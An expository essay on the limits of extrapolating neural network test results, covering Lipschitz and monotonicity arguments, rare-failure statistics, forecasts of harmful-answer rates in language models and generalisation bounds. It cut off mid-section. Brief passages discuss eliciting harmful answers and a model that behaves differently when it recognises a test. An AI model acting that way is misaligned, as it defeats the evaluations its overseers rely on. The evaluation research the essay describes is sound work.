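# Can theory justify extrapolating neural network performance beyond finite test results?

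## Why do engineers trust finite tests, and what do neural networks lack?

Extrapolation means using measured performance to infer performance that nobody has measured. Every approval of a bridge, a drug or a flight computer involves some extrapolation, because testers can try only a small part of what the product will meet in use. In many branches of engineering, a theory of how the untested cases relate to the tested ones supports the inference. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable exists for neural networks, the technology behind current image recognition and language models. The disagreement matters because developers and regulators rely on test scores when they judge whether such a system is safe to use.

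A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Its input is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Each layer of the network multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple fixed function, called the activation function. A common activation function replaces every negative number with zero. The last layer produces the output, such as ten scores, one for each digit from 0 to 9. Training sets the weights by running the network on examples with known answers, measuring the error, and adjusting the weights in small steps that reduce it. Nobody writes down a rule for telling a 3 from an 8, and whatever rule the trained network applies is implicit in its weights, of which there may be billions.

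Low error on the training examples proves little, because the training procedure chose the weights to make that error low. Developers therefore hold back some examples as a test set and measure the error on those. The statistical justification starts from independent sampling (i.i.d., for "independent and identically distributed"), the assumption that all examples come independently from one fixed probability distribution D. If f is the network and ℓ(f(x), y) is its error on an input x whose right answer is y, the population risk is the average error over the whole distribution, R(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] for (x, y) from D. Nobody can compute it directly, but the average error on the test set estimates it if the developers did not use those examples to choose f. The generalisation gap is the difference between the population risk and the training error. A network that only stores its training examples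 can have zero training error and a very large gap.

### Four extrapolations

Suppose a postal service's network for reading handwritten digits misreads 50 of 10,000 held-out digits. People may use this 0.5 percent error rate to support different claims.

The weakest claim is about new inputs from the same distribution, meaning other digits from the same mail, with the same writers and scanners in the same proportions. Independent sampling justifies extending the test result to these inputs. A stronger claim is about different inputs, such as mail from a country where people write a 1 with a long upstroke, or images from a new scanner. The test distribution (the distribution the test inputs come from) then no longer matches the inputs in use, and the 0.5 percent does not automatically apply to them.

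A claim about rare failures can be wrong even if the inputs never change. The postal service may want to claim that the network reads a 1 as a 9 less than once in a million digits, based on a test of 10,000 digits in which this error never occurred. If the true rate is one in a million, the probability of seeing no such errors in the test is 99 percent. If the rate is ten times higher, the probability is still about 90 percent, so the result barely distinguishes the two rates. Finally, the developers may want to predict how a network ten times the size would perform before they train it. The larger network is a different function, and the test results include no measurements of it.

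### What structure adds to a test

A finite set of test results is compatible with any behaviour on untested inputs. To draw conclusions about those inputs, a tester needs knowledge that rules out most of the possible behaviours. In engineering, this is usually a known property of the function being tested.

The simplest such property is a limit on how fast the output can change. Suppose a function f is L-Lipschitz, meaning that its output changes by at most L per unit of input, so |f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L|x − x′| for all x and x′. Let the input range from 0 to 1, and place tests at a spacing of h so that every untested input lies within h/2 of a tested one. Its output then differs from the nearest measured output by at most Lh/2. With h = 0.1, ten tests at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 cover the whole range, and if L is 2, the error is at most 0.1 everywhere. This guarantee is not probabilistic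 and needs no assumption about which inputs will turn up. It holds even for the worst input in the range, which testing a random sample cannot ensure.

The number of tests, however, grows quickly with the number of inputs. Two inputs at the same spacing need a grid of 10 by 10, or 100 tests. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs and needs 10^784 tests (taking the distance between two images to be the largest change in any one pixel). The observable universe contains an estimated 10^80 or so atoms. Most points on that grid are visual noise, but testing only the small region that contains recognisable digits would require a precise description of that region, which nobody has. Without one, a tester cannot place the grid or know when it is complete.

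Stronger knowledge about the function again reduces the number of tests needed. *Combining Testing and Proof to Gain High Assurance in Software* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Cyra, 2013) shows how this works for monotonic functions, whose output either never falls or never rises as the input increases. An analyst first proves from the code that the program is monotonic. Testers then run it at two inputs and find both outputs correct. At any input in between, the program's output must lie between those two values. So must the correct output, because the specification is also monotonic, so the error cannot exceed the difference between the two tested outputs. In the paper's smallest example, a program that adds 1 to its input, six correct results at 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 guarantee an error of at most 1 over the whole range. Without the proof, even thousands of tests would guarantee nothing about the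 untested inputs. For an accuracy r, expressed as a fraction of the full output range, the method needs at least 1 + 1/r tests, which is 5 for an accuracy of 25 percent and 101 for 1 percent.

Bishop and colleagues applied this to a commercial alarm unit with about 12,000 lines of code, which was being assessed for use in nuclear power plants. Fifteen days of static analysis and one day of testing produced a guarantee that the error in the unit's data processing stays within 1 percent of the input range. Some of the monotonicity proofs were done by hand, since one function ran to over 1,000 lines, so the guarantee depends on those proofs being correct.

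They also consider functions of several inputs, which include neural networks. If k tests suffice for one input, a monotonic function of n inputs needs roughly (nk)^n, which is as infeasible for 784 pixels as testing the grid was. But if the analyst can show that the function applies the same one-variable function to each input and adds up the results, k tests are enough for any number of inputs. Having many inputs therefore makes testing infeasible only when the analyst knows too little about the function, as with the digit reader. Its score for an 8 should rise with the brightness of some pixels and fall with the brightness of those inside the two loops, but which pixels these are depends on where and how the writer drew the digit.

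### Continuity in machines, software and networks

The classic explanation of why this kind of reasoning is hard to apply to software comes from David Parnas, a software engineer who resigned in June 1985 from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the United States programme for defence against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) divides engineering products by the mathematics that describes them. Continuous functions describe analog systems, so small changes in the input cause correspondingly small changes in the output, and the systems contain "no hidden surprises". An engineer who keeps the components within their operating range, and tests that they are within it, can rely on the analysis for the cases between tests. Early digital devices lacked continuity but had so few states that engineers could test them all. Computer hardware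 has vastly more states, but manufacturers build it from many copies of small circuits and can test each circuit exhaustively.

Parnas argued that software has neither advantage. It has an enormous number of states, little repetition, and no continuity, because a single branch in a program can send two nearly equal inputs down different paths. He considered mathematical logic the natural replacement for continuous mathematics, but thought the resulting expressions were too complex for people or computers to handle at the time. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) drew the same contrast two decades later. Physical continuity lets engineers infer widely from a few sample points, while limited testing of software rarely gives compelling evidence about behaviour under all conditions, so analysis is also needed. One of its examples is a car in which the air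 bags deployed if the driver braked with the radio on while someone operated a rear window. Knowing how the car body behaves in a crash would not have revealed this fault, which engineers found by simulating the electronic design.

The claim that software is not continuous is true of most complete systems but not of every program inside them. Standard sorting algorithms, for example, are full of branches, but if each number in a list changes by at most 1, each number in the sorted list also changes by at most 1. Computer scientists have since developed largely automatic methods that prove such properties from the code. The main step is to check that wherever a tiny change in input could switch the program between branches, both branches give the same result, just as the two halves of the absolute-value function meet at zero. The property can hold for one output of a program and fail for another.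 In a route planner, the length of the shortest route changes gradually with the lengths of the roads, but the route itself can jump from one side of a city to the other.

Neural networks run as software, but most of them compute continuous functions, because multiplication, addition and the usual activation functions are continuous, and so is any chain of continuous functions. Parnas's objection, taken literally, therefore does not apply to them. But continuity guarantees only that a sufficiently small change in input has a small effect, without limiting how small that change must be. When Parnas wrote of correspondingly small changes, he meant something stronger, closer to a Lipschitz function with a modest L.

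In a network, L can be very large because rates of change multiply from layer to layer. If each of ten layers can enlarge a difference between two inputs by a factor of at most 3, all ten together may enlarge it by up to 3^10, or 59,049. With that L, keeping Lh/2 at 0.1 would require tests about 3.4 millionths apart, or some 295,000 tests for a single input number. The true rate may be far below this product, but it is hard to compute. Adversarial examples (tiny alterations to an input that make a network change its answer) show that it is high in at least some directions.

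A digit reader's scores vary continuously, but its answer is the digit with the highest score, so the answer changes abruptly where the top two scores cross. In language models, the inputs are discrete too. There is no prompt between one with a full stop and the same prompt without it, so continuity does not limit how much the answer may change when the full stop is removed.

### The argument from causal theory

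The computer scientist Stanovsky, the legal scholar Keydar and their colleagues argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) that safety benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for AI models, cannot assure anyone that a model is safe before its release. They say regulators in other fields can rely on tests because a causal theory connects the test to later behaviour. For crash tests, that theory is Newtonian mechanics. Force equals mass times acceleration, so a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should withstand one at any lower speed. For drugs, they point to dosing by body weight and representative sampling of patients. They admit that nobody can explain some drug side effects, but say that scientists then revise the theory and regulators revise the rules. They argue that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, has no causal theory to revise. They conclude that regulators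 should set rules by field of application, with mandatory human oversight where errors are grave and warning labels elsewhere.

Stanovsky and colleagues published the first version in January 2025 and a revised version with a supporting experiment in December. They took 160 dangerous requests from AIR-Bench, a benchmark that follows the categories of government regulations and company policies, and wrote each in 20 ways that differed in formatting or instructions but kept the harmful content. They gave these to 11 openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and had another model judge whether each of the 35,200 responses was a proper refusal. The safety score varied between phrasings by at least 5 percent for most models and by as much as 20 percent for Mixtral 8x7B. Out of 45 pairs of phrasings, a median of 11 differed statistically significantly, where chance alone would produce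 about two. The effect therefore looks real for these models, though none is near the frontier in 2026.

The argument fits crash tests well but drug trials badly. A crash test is a form of the monotonicity method, because physics proves that damage rises with speed, so one test covers every milder crash of the same type. In a drug trial, if researchers pick patients at random from a population, the share who react badly estimates the share in the population, whether or not anyone knows how the drug works. Actual trials enrol volunteers and randomise who receives the drug, which still gives a sound comparison for the people enrolled without any knowledge of mechanism. Mechanism becomes important when doctors apply the result to people unlike those in the trial, such as children, or to a much higher dose. Stanovsky and colleagues cite thalidomide, a drug for morning sickness that caused severe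 birth defects in thousands of infants, as a failure of scientific measurement. The victims were unborn children, whom a trial measuring only the reactions of adult patients does not sample.

The same reasoning applies to a network. An independent test set estimates a system's population risk equally well whether or not anyone understands the system. Requiring a causal theory for all testing is therefore too strict. The requirement is relevant mainly to extrapolation outside the sampled population, where the case for it is considerably stronger.

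Stanovsky and colleagues consider whether developers could build benchmarks from representative user interactions. They object that developers modify their models repeatedly until they pass, so some eventually pass by exploiting accidental patterns in the benchmark, and that researchers have seen this even when the test questions were secret. This is a fair but limited objection to much current practice. Repeated tuning breaks the condition that nobody used the test examples to choose the model, but an evaluator can restore that condition by drawing a fresh sample once the model is final. Doing so takes money and discipline, but no theory of deep learning. The experiment with phrasings also supports only a limited conclusion, that one phrasing per request is a poor sample of the ways people write. A benchmark that sampled phrasings as well as requests would have included this variation in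 its estimate.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, defends testing but reaches a comparable position. Kaur accepts the recent criticisms of safety benchmarks but denies that they make benchmarks nearly worthless. In Kaur's view, an evaluation supports a claim about use if the sample is large enough, the test inputs represent the inputs in use, and good performance extends beyond the particular items in the test. Kaur argues that after thalidomide, medical researchers kept running trials and learned to calculate how much a trial of a given size can show. Kaur calculates that existing benchmarks are adequate for harms that occur about once in a hundred prompts and far too small for those that occur once in ten thousand. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), a review of 210 safety benchmarks, also favours improving them and makes ten recommendations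 drawn from safety engineering and measurement theory. It found that 79 percent of the benchmarks reduce safety to pass or fail rates and ignore how severe a failure is.

However, Kaur concedes nearly everything the critics need about inputs that differ from those tested. A model might give harmful answers only to certain prompts, which are so rare in the test distribution that the test includes none of them, but so common in use that the model fails almost every time. Such a model could still get a perfect test result. Ruling this out requires what Kaur calls a linking assumption between the two distributions, which mechanics provides for crash tests. The two sides therefore disagree less about what testing requires than about how often that requirement matters.

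*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) repeats the criticism made in the earlier *Beyond Benchmarks*, which Perl co-wrote, but proposes a statistical certificate to replace benchmarks. A public authority first sets an acceptable failure probability and a range of input disturbances, such as glare on a camera. A testing tool then generates random disturbances around an input and records, for each one, the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong answer. It fits a normal distribution to these values and calculates the probability that confidence in a wrong answer crosses a set threshold. A companion tool averages the results over many inputs and adds a margin of error. The procedure doesn't require access to the network's weights, and the certificate does not cover inputs outside the stated range.

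The tool calculates failure probabilities from a fitted curve, so it can report rates far lower than the tests could show directly. This extrapolation to rarer failures depends on the shape of the curve. Levy and Perl report that the tool's estimates came within 1 percent of exact counts on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks. They also acknowledge that the formal guarantee fails when the values do not follow a normal distribution, as often happens when the disturbance is a typing error in a prompt to a language model. Their worked case, an emergency braking system for cars, is a proof of concept without a real deployed system, and it adopts the aviation limit of one failure in a billion hours. Agreement within 1 percent cannot support probabilities that small, because the permitted discrepancy is ten million times larger than one in a billion. A normality check cannot confirm them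 either, because it tests the curve only where recorded values fell. The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its true value. At 99 percent confidence, a margin of one in a billion requires more than 2 × 10^18 test images.

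## How much does a finite test prove on its own?

A random sample from the test distribution supports a guarantee about new inputs from that distribution, without any theory of the network. The trained digit reader errs on some set of possible images. Nobody knows what that set looks like, and it may be one compact region or millions of scattered specks. Whatever its shape, the set has a total probability under the test distribution. If each error counts as 1 and each right answer as 0, that probability is the population risk R. Each image drawn at random lands in the set with probability R, so the number of errors in n independent draws behaves like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. R can therefore be estimated from the test errors without knowing how the network works.

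Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of test examples needed for a chosen margin of error. If R̂ is the error rate on n test examples, the probability that it differs from the true rate by ε or more is at most 2exp(−2nε²). For a margin of 1 percentage point (ε = 0.01) and 95 percent confidence, we set this bound to 0.05 and get n = ln(40)/(2 × 0.01²), or about 18,400 examples. The formula does not include the number of weights or pixels, so the number of examples does not explode as it did with the grid of tests. However, a margin of 0.1 points takes a hundred times as many examples, about 1.84 million.

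Because the inequality holds for any error rate, including the hardest case near 50 percent, its margin is wider than necessary when errors are few. For the network that misread 50 of 10,000 digits, it gives a margin of 1.4 percentage points. An exact calculation from the binomial distribution puts the true error rate between roughly 0.37 and 0.66 percent.

A system that fails with probability p passes all n independent tests with probability (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5 percent when np is about 3, so n tests without a failure show, at 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A postal service that saw no 1 read as a 9 in 10,000 digits can claim a rate below about 3 in 10,000 for that error. To claim a rate below one in a million, it needs about 3 million digits without that error.

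Both results concern an average over the distribution. If 100 of the 10,000 test digits came from children and the network read all of them correctly, the rule of three still allows an error rate of up to about 3 percent on children's writing.

### When the guarantee fails

The draws must be independent. Suppose 100 writers supplied 100 digits each, and errors on digits by the same writer have a correlation of 0.1. The standard correction in survey statistics divides the sample size by 1 + 99 × 0.1, so the 10,000 digits carry about as much information as 920 independent ones. The draws must also come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Littlewood (2000), in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, points out that a program's reliability depends on its environment, and that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at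 another. He knew of no technique for testing a program in one environment and predicting its reliability in a different one.

The system must stay fixed too. When a programmer repairs a fault, the repair may introduce a new one, and the earlier record puts no limit on how bad the new fault could be. Littlewood therefore recommends the conservative course of treating the repaired program as new and counting only the failure-free running since the repair. The case for this is stronger with networks, because further training can change every weight, while a repair to ordinary code may change only a few lines.

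Grading errors weaken the result. If the grader catches only half of all failures, a test of n examples with no reported failures limits the true failure rate to 6/n instead of 3/n. False alarms matter less if somebody can check them by hand.

Developers break the last condition, that nobody used the test examples to choose the model, more often than the others. A larger test set can make up for some reuse. If they fix 1,000 candidate models in advance and want all 1,000 test scores to be within 1 point of the truth, they need about 53,000 examples instead of 18,400, because the sample size grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. That calculation fails once they look at each score before deciding what to try next. Each result can then change which models they test, so a thousand yes-or-no answers can lead to 2^1000 different models.

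Repeated scoring on the same test can inflate a result even if nobody sees the questions. For example, someone could submit 1,000 sets of random answers to a test with 10,000 yes-or-no questions. About half of the sets would score slightly above 50 percent by luck, and reversing the answers in the others would put them above 50 percent too. Taking the most common answer to each question across all 1,000 sets would then score about 60 percent on this test but 50 percent on any fresh one. Real developers do not behave like this, and replications of the ImageNet image test, which a later section covers, found much milder effects. Still, an evaluator who cannot draw a fresh sample must limit what the scores reveal from the start to keep the mathematical guarantee.

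### Failures too rare to test for

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test software to the reliability that aviation requires. Their example is a system whose probability of failure in a 10-hour mission must be at most 10^-9. If failures arrive at a constant rate, a system at that limit would run for an average of about 10^10 hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the expected wait for the first failure to 114 years, but a single failure would be weak evidence about the rate. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the system meets the requirement would, by the rule of three, take three times as long, with no failure in any copy.

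Butler and Finelli also asked whether the debugging record could shorten the test. In an earlier NASA experiment, a program's failure probability per input was 98 percent after one bug had been removed and 0.08 percent after six. A straight line fitted the logarithms of these probabilities reasonably well. At ten inputs per second, the aviation requirement corresponds to 2.78 × 10^-15 failures per input, which the extended line reaches after 23 bugs have been removed. Even if the trend held for another eleven orders of magnitude, as they assumed for the sake of argument, finding the 23rd bug would take an expected 340,000 years of testing, because the inputs that trigger it are so rare.

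Their argument has one exception: a system that receives few inputs in use but can process them quickly in the laboratory needs far less test time. The expected test time is approximately RKt/P, where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per unit of time in use, t is the length of the mission and P is the permitted failure probability. If testing one input takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input per day needs 1.3 years of tests, and one that receives one per month needs 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this exception had little practical use for the systems they had in mind. A flight controller handles at least ten inputs per second, and checking whether each answer is right often takes longer than producing it.

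Language models' answers are easier to produce than to judge. Developers can generate them cheaply and run thousands of copies of a model in parallel. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model gives dangerous instructions in fewer than one in a million conversations. By the rule of three, the developer needs 3 million answers without a failure, which a large developer can generate. If an expert needs five minutes to judge each one, grading takes 250,000 hours, or about 140 working years. An automatic grader that raises a false alarm once in a thousand answers leaves the experts only 3,000 cases, or 250 hours of work. But the developer can't easily measure how many dangerous answers the grader misses, because that requires a collection of the real failures the test was supposed to find.

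It is also hard to sample the queries a new model will receive. A developer can replay recorded conversations, but these come from users of an earlier model, who may have asked for different things because that model could do less. A heavily used model also has to meet a higher standard. At a billion queries per day, one failure in a million means a thousand failures daily. To show that fewer than one per day should be expected, the developer would need 3 billion failure-free answers, which is three days of the whole service's traffic. And if a model works alone for several hours on one task, testers can no longer run it much faster than users do.

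The exception therefore applies best to short exchanges in which a program can recognise failures, such as revealing a particular password, without error. It does not cover most of the harms evaluators worry about.

### What earlier evidence adds

Assessors usually have some prior knowledge, and engineers may hope that a good development process makes up for missing test hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, examined this hope with Bayesian statistics, in which the assessor updates a prior belief about the failure rate using the test results. If a program has run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it runs for a further time t without failing is ((b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t))^a, where a and b describe the prior belief. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, this reduces to t₀/(t₀ + t), so an even chance of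 10^9 further hours without a failure requires 10^9 hours of failure-free testing.

A strong prior belief can justify a stronger conclusion than a finite test alone, but most of the support for that conclusion then comes from the prior. In one example, an assessor wants to conclude that a system's median time to failure is a million hours, but will test it for only a thousand. The assessor can reach that conclusion only by essentially believing in the million hours before the test.

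The same developer's past successes could support such a belief. But Littlewood and Strigini show that after n successful projects and no failures, someone who started with no prior knowledge of the developer's success rate should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the new product still has a one in twelve chance of missing its target. Even this estimate is optimistic, because it treats all the projects as alike. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no accepted way to measure how similar two software projects are, and the comparison is even less reliable for a new network built to do things its predecessors could not.

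Choosing a and b is awkward, because a convenient formula can make the prior more optimistic than the assessor intended. Littlewood, Strigini and others later worked on conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. The assessor states only a belief that they can defend, and the calculation uses the least favourable prior consistent with it. Suppose the assessor is 90 percent sure that a program has no faults. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 10 percent at a failure rate near 1/n, which is high enough to matter and low enough for the program to pass n tests fairly often. After n tests without a failure, the probability of failure on the next input is then at most about 0.04/n. An assessor who started in ignorance would put it at about 1/n, so the prior belief lowers the estimate by a factor of 25. Even so, a claim of 10^-9 per input takes some 40 million tests.

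An assessor cannot use this belief for most neural networks. The digit reader has obvious faults. A language model usually picks each word at random from a list of probabilities, and unless the developer cuts off the unlikely words, every word has a probability above zero, and so does every harmful answer. The assessor can still claim confidence that the failure rate is below some small value, but needs evidence for that value, which usually comes from more testing.

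The statistics work well for modest requirements. Littlewood cites the computerised protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, which was allowed to fail on at most one in 1,000 demands to shut down the reactor. About 3,000 representative demands without a failure support that rate at 95 percent confidence, and the system underwent extensive statistical testing after licensing. According to Littlewood and Strigini, guidelines for the British nuclear industry did not allow assuming a failure rate below one in 10,000 demands for safety-critical software. Supporting the one in 10,000 limit at the same confidence would take about 30,000 tests without a failure.

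### Miles without a death

The same arithmetic applies to neural networks already in use, such as those that drive cars. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation started from the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that they are no worse than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Showing that the cars are 20 percent better would take some 11 billion miles, because the test would have to distinguish between two similar death rates.

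Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has since accumulated enough miles to test part of this. In a peer-reviewed 2025 study of 56.7 million miles without a human driver, Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, found that the taxis had about 85 percent fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury than human drivers in the same cities. This is strong evidence about injuries, which are common enough to count. But at the average American rate, about 0.6 deaths would be expected in 56.7 million miles, so a record of this length is weak evidence about deaths on its own. Inferring fewer deaths from fewer injuries requires assuming that the two fall together, which may well be true, but the support for that assumption comes from knowledge about crashes rather than from the sample.

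### Forecasting failures that no test showed

The rule of three uses only the fact that no failure occurred. A test can also record how close each input came to causing one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at the AI developer Anthropic, used such near misses to forecast failures in deployments up to about 1,000 times as large as the test.

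The elicitation probability of a query is the probability that the model responds to it with the unwanted behaviour. If a model complies with a dangerous request once in 10,000 tries on average, this probability is 10^-4, and a test with one answer per query would almost certainly record a refusal and miss the risk. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports many such queries among 313 harmful requests put to five small, openly available models. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6 percent of the requests when it produced only its most likely answer to each. When it produced 10,000 random answers per request, 74 percent of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

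Jones and colleagues measure the elicitation probabilities of a few hundred queries and use them to estimate the highest probability among many more. They rely on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that hydrologists use to estimate the worst flood in a century from shorter records. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values in big samples follow one of three families of distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel family for the score ψ = −log(−log p), where p is the elicitation probability. Under this assumption, log S(ψ) is close to a straight line for high scores, where S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to higher scores.

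In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies −log p by the same factor, where p is the probability that the most dangerous query elicits a harmful answer. Suppose the top 1 percent of queries starts at a probability of one in a million, and the top 0.1 percent at one in 10,000, so that −log p shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third at each further step, the top 0.01 percent starts at about 0.2 percent and the top 0.001 percent at about 1.7 percent. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and never saw a harmful answer would then expect a deployment with 100,000 queries to include one that elicits a harmful answer about once in 60 attempts.

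In the main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a language model write 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. To save compute, they mostly measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If both figures describe the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have missed by a factor of more than a thousand on average. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was too low 72 percent of the time and had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

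The results were better for the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a set threshold, with errors of about 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.3 to 4 for the bell curve. For the probability of at least one harmful answer in a whole deployment, forecasts from 1,000 queries covered deployments of up to 500,000 queries, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller, more realistic experiment, in which they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a key term. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the most dangerous request would succeed more than half the time.

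Errors of this size are tolerable for a warning system. A developer who learns that trouble is likely somewhere between 10,000 and a million queries can act on it. But the method provides a much weaker guarantee than the rule of three, which doesn't require fitting a curve. The forecasts assume that queries in use come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that attackers do not adapt to the model. They are based on ten data points, and the theorem does not specify how large a sample must be before the straight line appears. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel family partly by analogy with scaling laws, the formulas that relate a model's loss to its size. They think the method could extend to billions of queries, but the longest forecast they checked covers far fewer.

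A more basic limitation is that the line can only predict failures that resemble the near misses. The forecast would miss the failures of Kaur's hypothetical model, which gives harmful answers only to a few very rare prompts, because the other prompts need not show a raised elicitation probability. It would also miss the failures of a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test, which a later section discusses.

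Measuring the elicitation probabilities also takes many samples, and Angell and colleagues reduced the number with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that often produces harmful answers. Each harmful answer x from this version gets weight p(x)/q(x), where p is its probability under the original model and q its probability under the unsafe one. Averaging these weights over all sampled answers, with harmless ones counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of how often the original model gives harmful answers. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 were enough for a probability near 10^-4. The brute-force checks used 10,000 answers per query, so they cannot confirm estimates far below 10^-4.

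The estimate can go wrong if the unsafe version of the model fails in different ways from the original. If the original has two routes to a harmful answer and the unsafe version almost always takes the first, a typical sample misses the second and the estimate comes out too low. When the second route does occasionally appear, it gets an enormous weight. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) identifies this under-coverage as a cause of unstable or collapsed estimates, even when the unsafe version fails often. The method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) does without an unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers whose internal signals suggest that harm is becoming more likely.

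Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking rewrites of a query can change its elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore poor evidence about another, although they report that estimates from many queries helped predict the risk on unseen ones.

### Estimates from inside the model

All these methods still have to produce the failure, or something close to it. A research programme at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation in California, aims to avoid this. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, call the task low probability estimation. The goal is to estimate how often a model produces a certain output when that output is too rare to appear in a sample, given the model and an exact description of the input distribution. They use an example to explain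 why searching for failures may not be enough. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that leads to a chosen output, but it is still possible to estimate that output's probability by treating the function as random.

Wu and Hilton tested the idea on language models with one, two and four layers, which are tiny by current standards. The inputs were strings of words or symbols chosen independently of each other, from eight distributions such as Python code fragments and Spanish word pieces. Each method estimated the probability of a single next token (a word or part of a word), whose true value was between 10^-9 and 10^-5. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, and allowed each estimation method only 2^16, or 65,536, model runs.

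Two methods used importance sampling and searched for inputs that produce the target. Two others used what Wu and Hilton call activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's internal values and estimates the rare event's probability from the tail. The better of these two splits the internal state for each input into two components that are uncorrelated across the sample. It then treats the components as independent and combines every first component with every second one. This turns 65,536 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones, enough to include events that never occurred in the real sample.

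Importance sampling performed best, the recombination method came second, and a simple bell-curve fit was barely better than guessing a constant. However, Wu and Hilton adjusted every method's raw estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew, and no evaluator would have that help in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models without that adjustment. For the rarest tokens, the importance sampling methods often found no triggering input and returned zero, while the recombination method overestimated. Uncorrelated components need not be independent, and the difference matters most in the tail. The paper proposes splitting the rare event into stages. An event with a probability of 10^-9 can be split into nine stages with a probability of one in ten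 each, which is common enough to sample. At each stage, the method keeps the model's internal states that come closest to producing the target and varies them, until some produce it.

The new method gave less biased estimates than recombination, though they scattered more from token to token. Which method ranked first depended on how errors were weighted, and recombination is preferable if underestimating a danger is much worse than overestimating it. The new method also assumes a shape for the distribution of internal states, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to a poor fit in the tail. The measured probabilities used as true values are also uncertain for such rare events, since an event with probability 10^-9 occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion trials.

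Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, go furthest towards replacing the sample with a calculation. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the simple layered network described at the start. They describe the input distribution by its averages, its correlations and some measures of how far it departs from a bell curve, then use the weights to calculate how each layer changes that description, without running any inputs through the network. For networks with a fixed number of layers, they prove that the best version of this method reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling, by a factor that grows with layer width. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by more than a factor of 100. Its advantage was larger for rarer events.

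In this case, theory does extend beyond the test results, but only under narrow conditions. The weights were random, so the networks had learned nothing, and training creates the kind of dependence between units that such approximations leave out. The proof covers polynomial activation functions and bounds the average error over many random networks, so a particular network could still be far off. The inputs came from a normal distribution, which has a simple formula, whereas nobody has a formula for what people will ask a language model.

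## Can generalisation bounds certify a neural network?

Training error cannot support the guarantee that a held-out test does, because training searches for weights that make that error low. Learning theorists have tried to correct for this search and derive a guarantee from the training examples themselves. The result is a generalisation bound, a theorem that limits the generalisation gap (population risk minus training error) with a stated probability. A good bound would remove the need to set test examples aside, and it might explain why networks with far more weights than training examples work on new inputs. It still assumes independent sampling, so it covers only new inputs from the same distribution.

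Most bounds for realistic networks have been vacuous, meaning they guarantee nothing better than random guessing would achieve. For example, a theorem that a digit classifier misreads at most 1,490 percent of images is true but useless, because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent.

### One guarantee for every possible choice

Theorists usually correct for the search with uniform convergence. Suppose training can only return functions from some class H. If training error is close to population risk for every function in H, it is close for the one that training returns. Uniform convergence requires the largest value of |R(f) − R̂(f)| over all f in H to be below some ε with probability at least 1 − δ, where R̂(f) is now the error on the n training examples.

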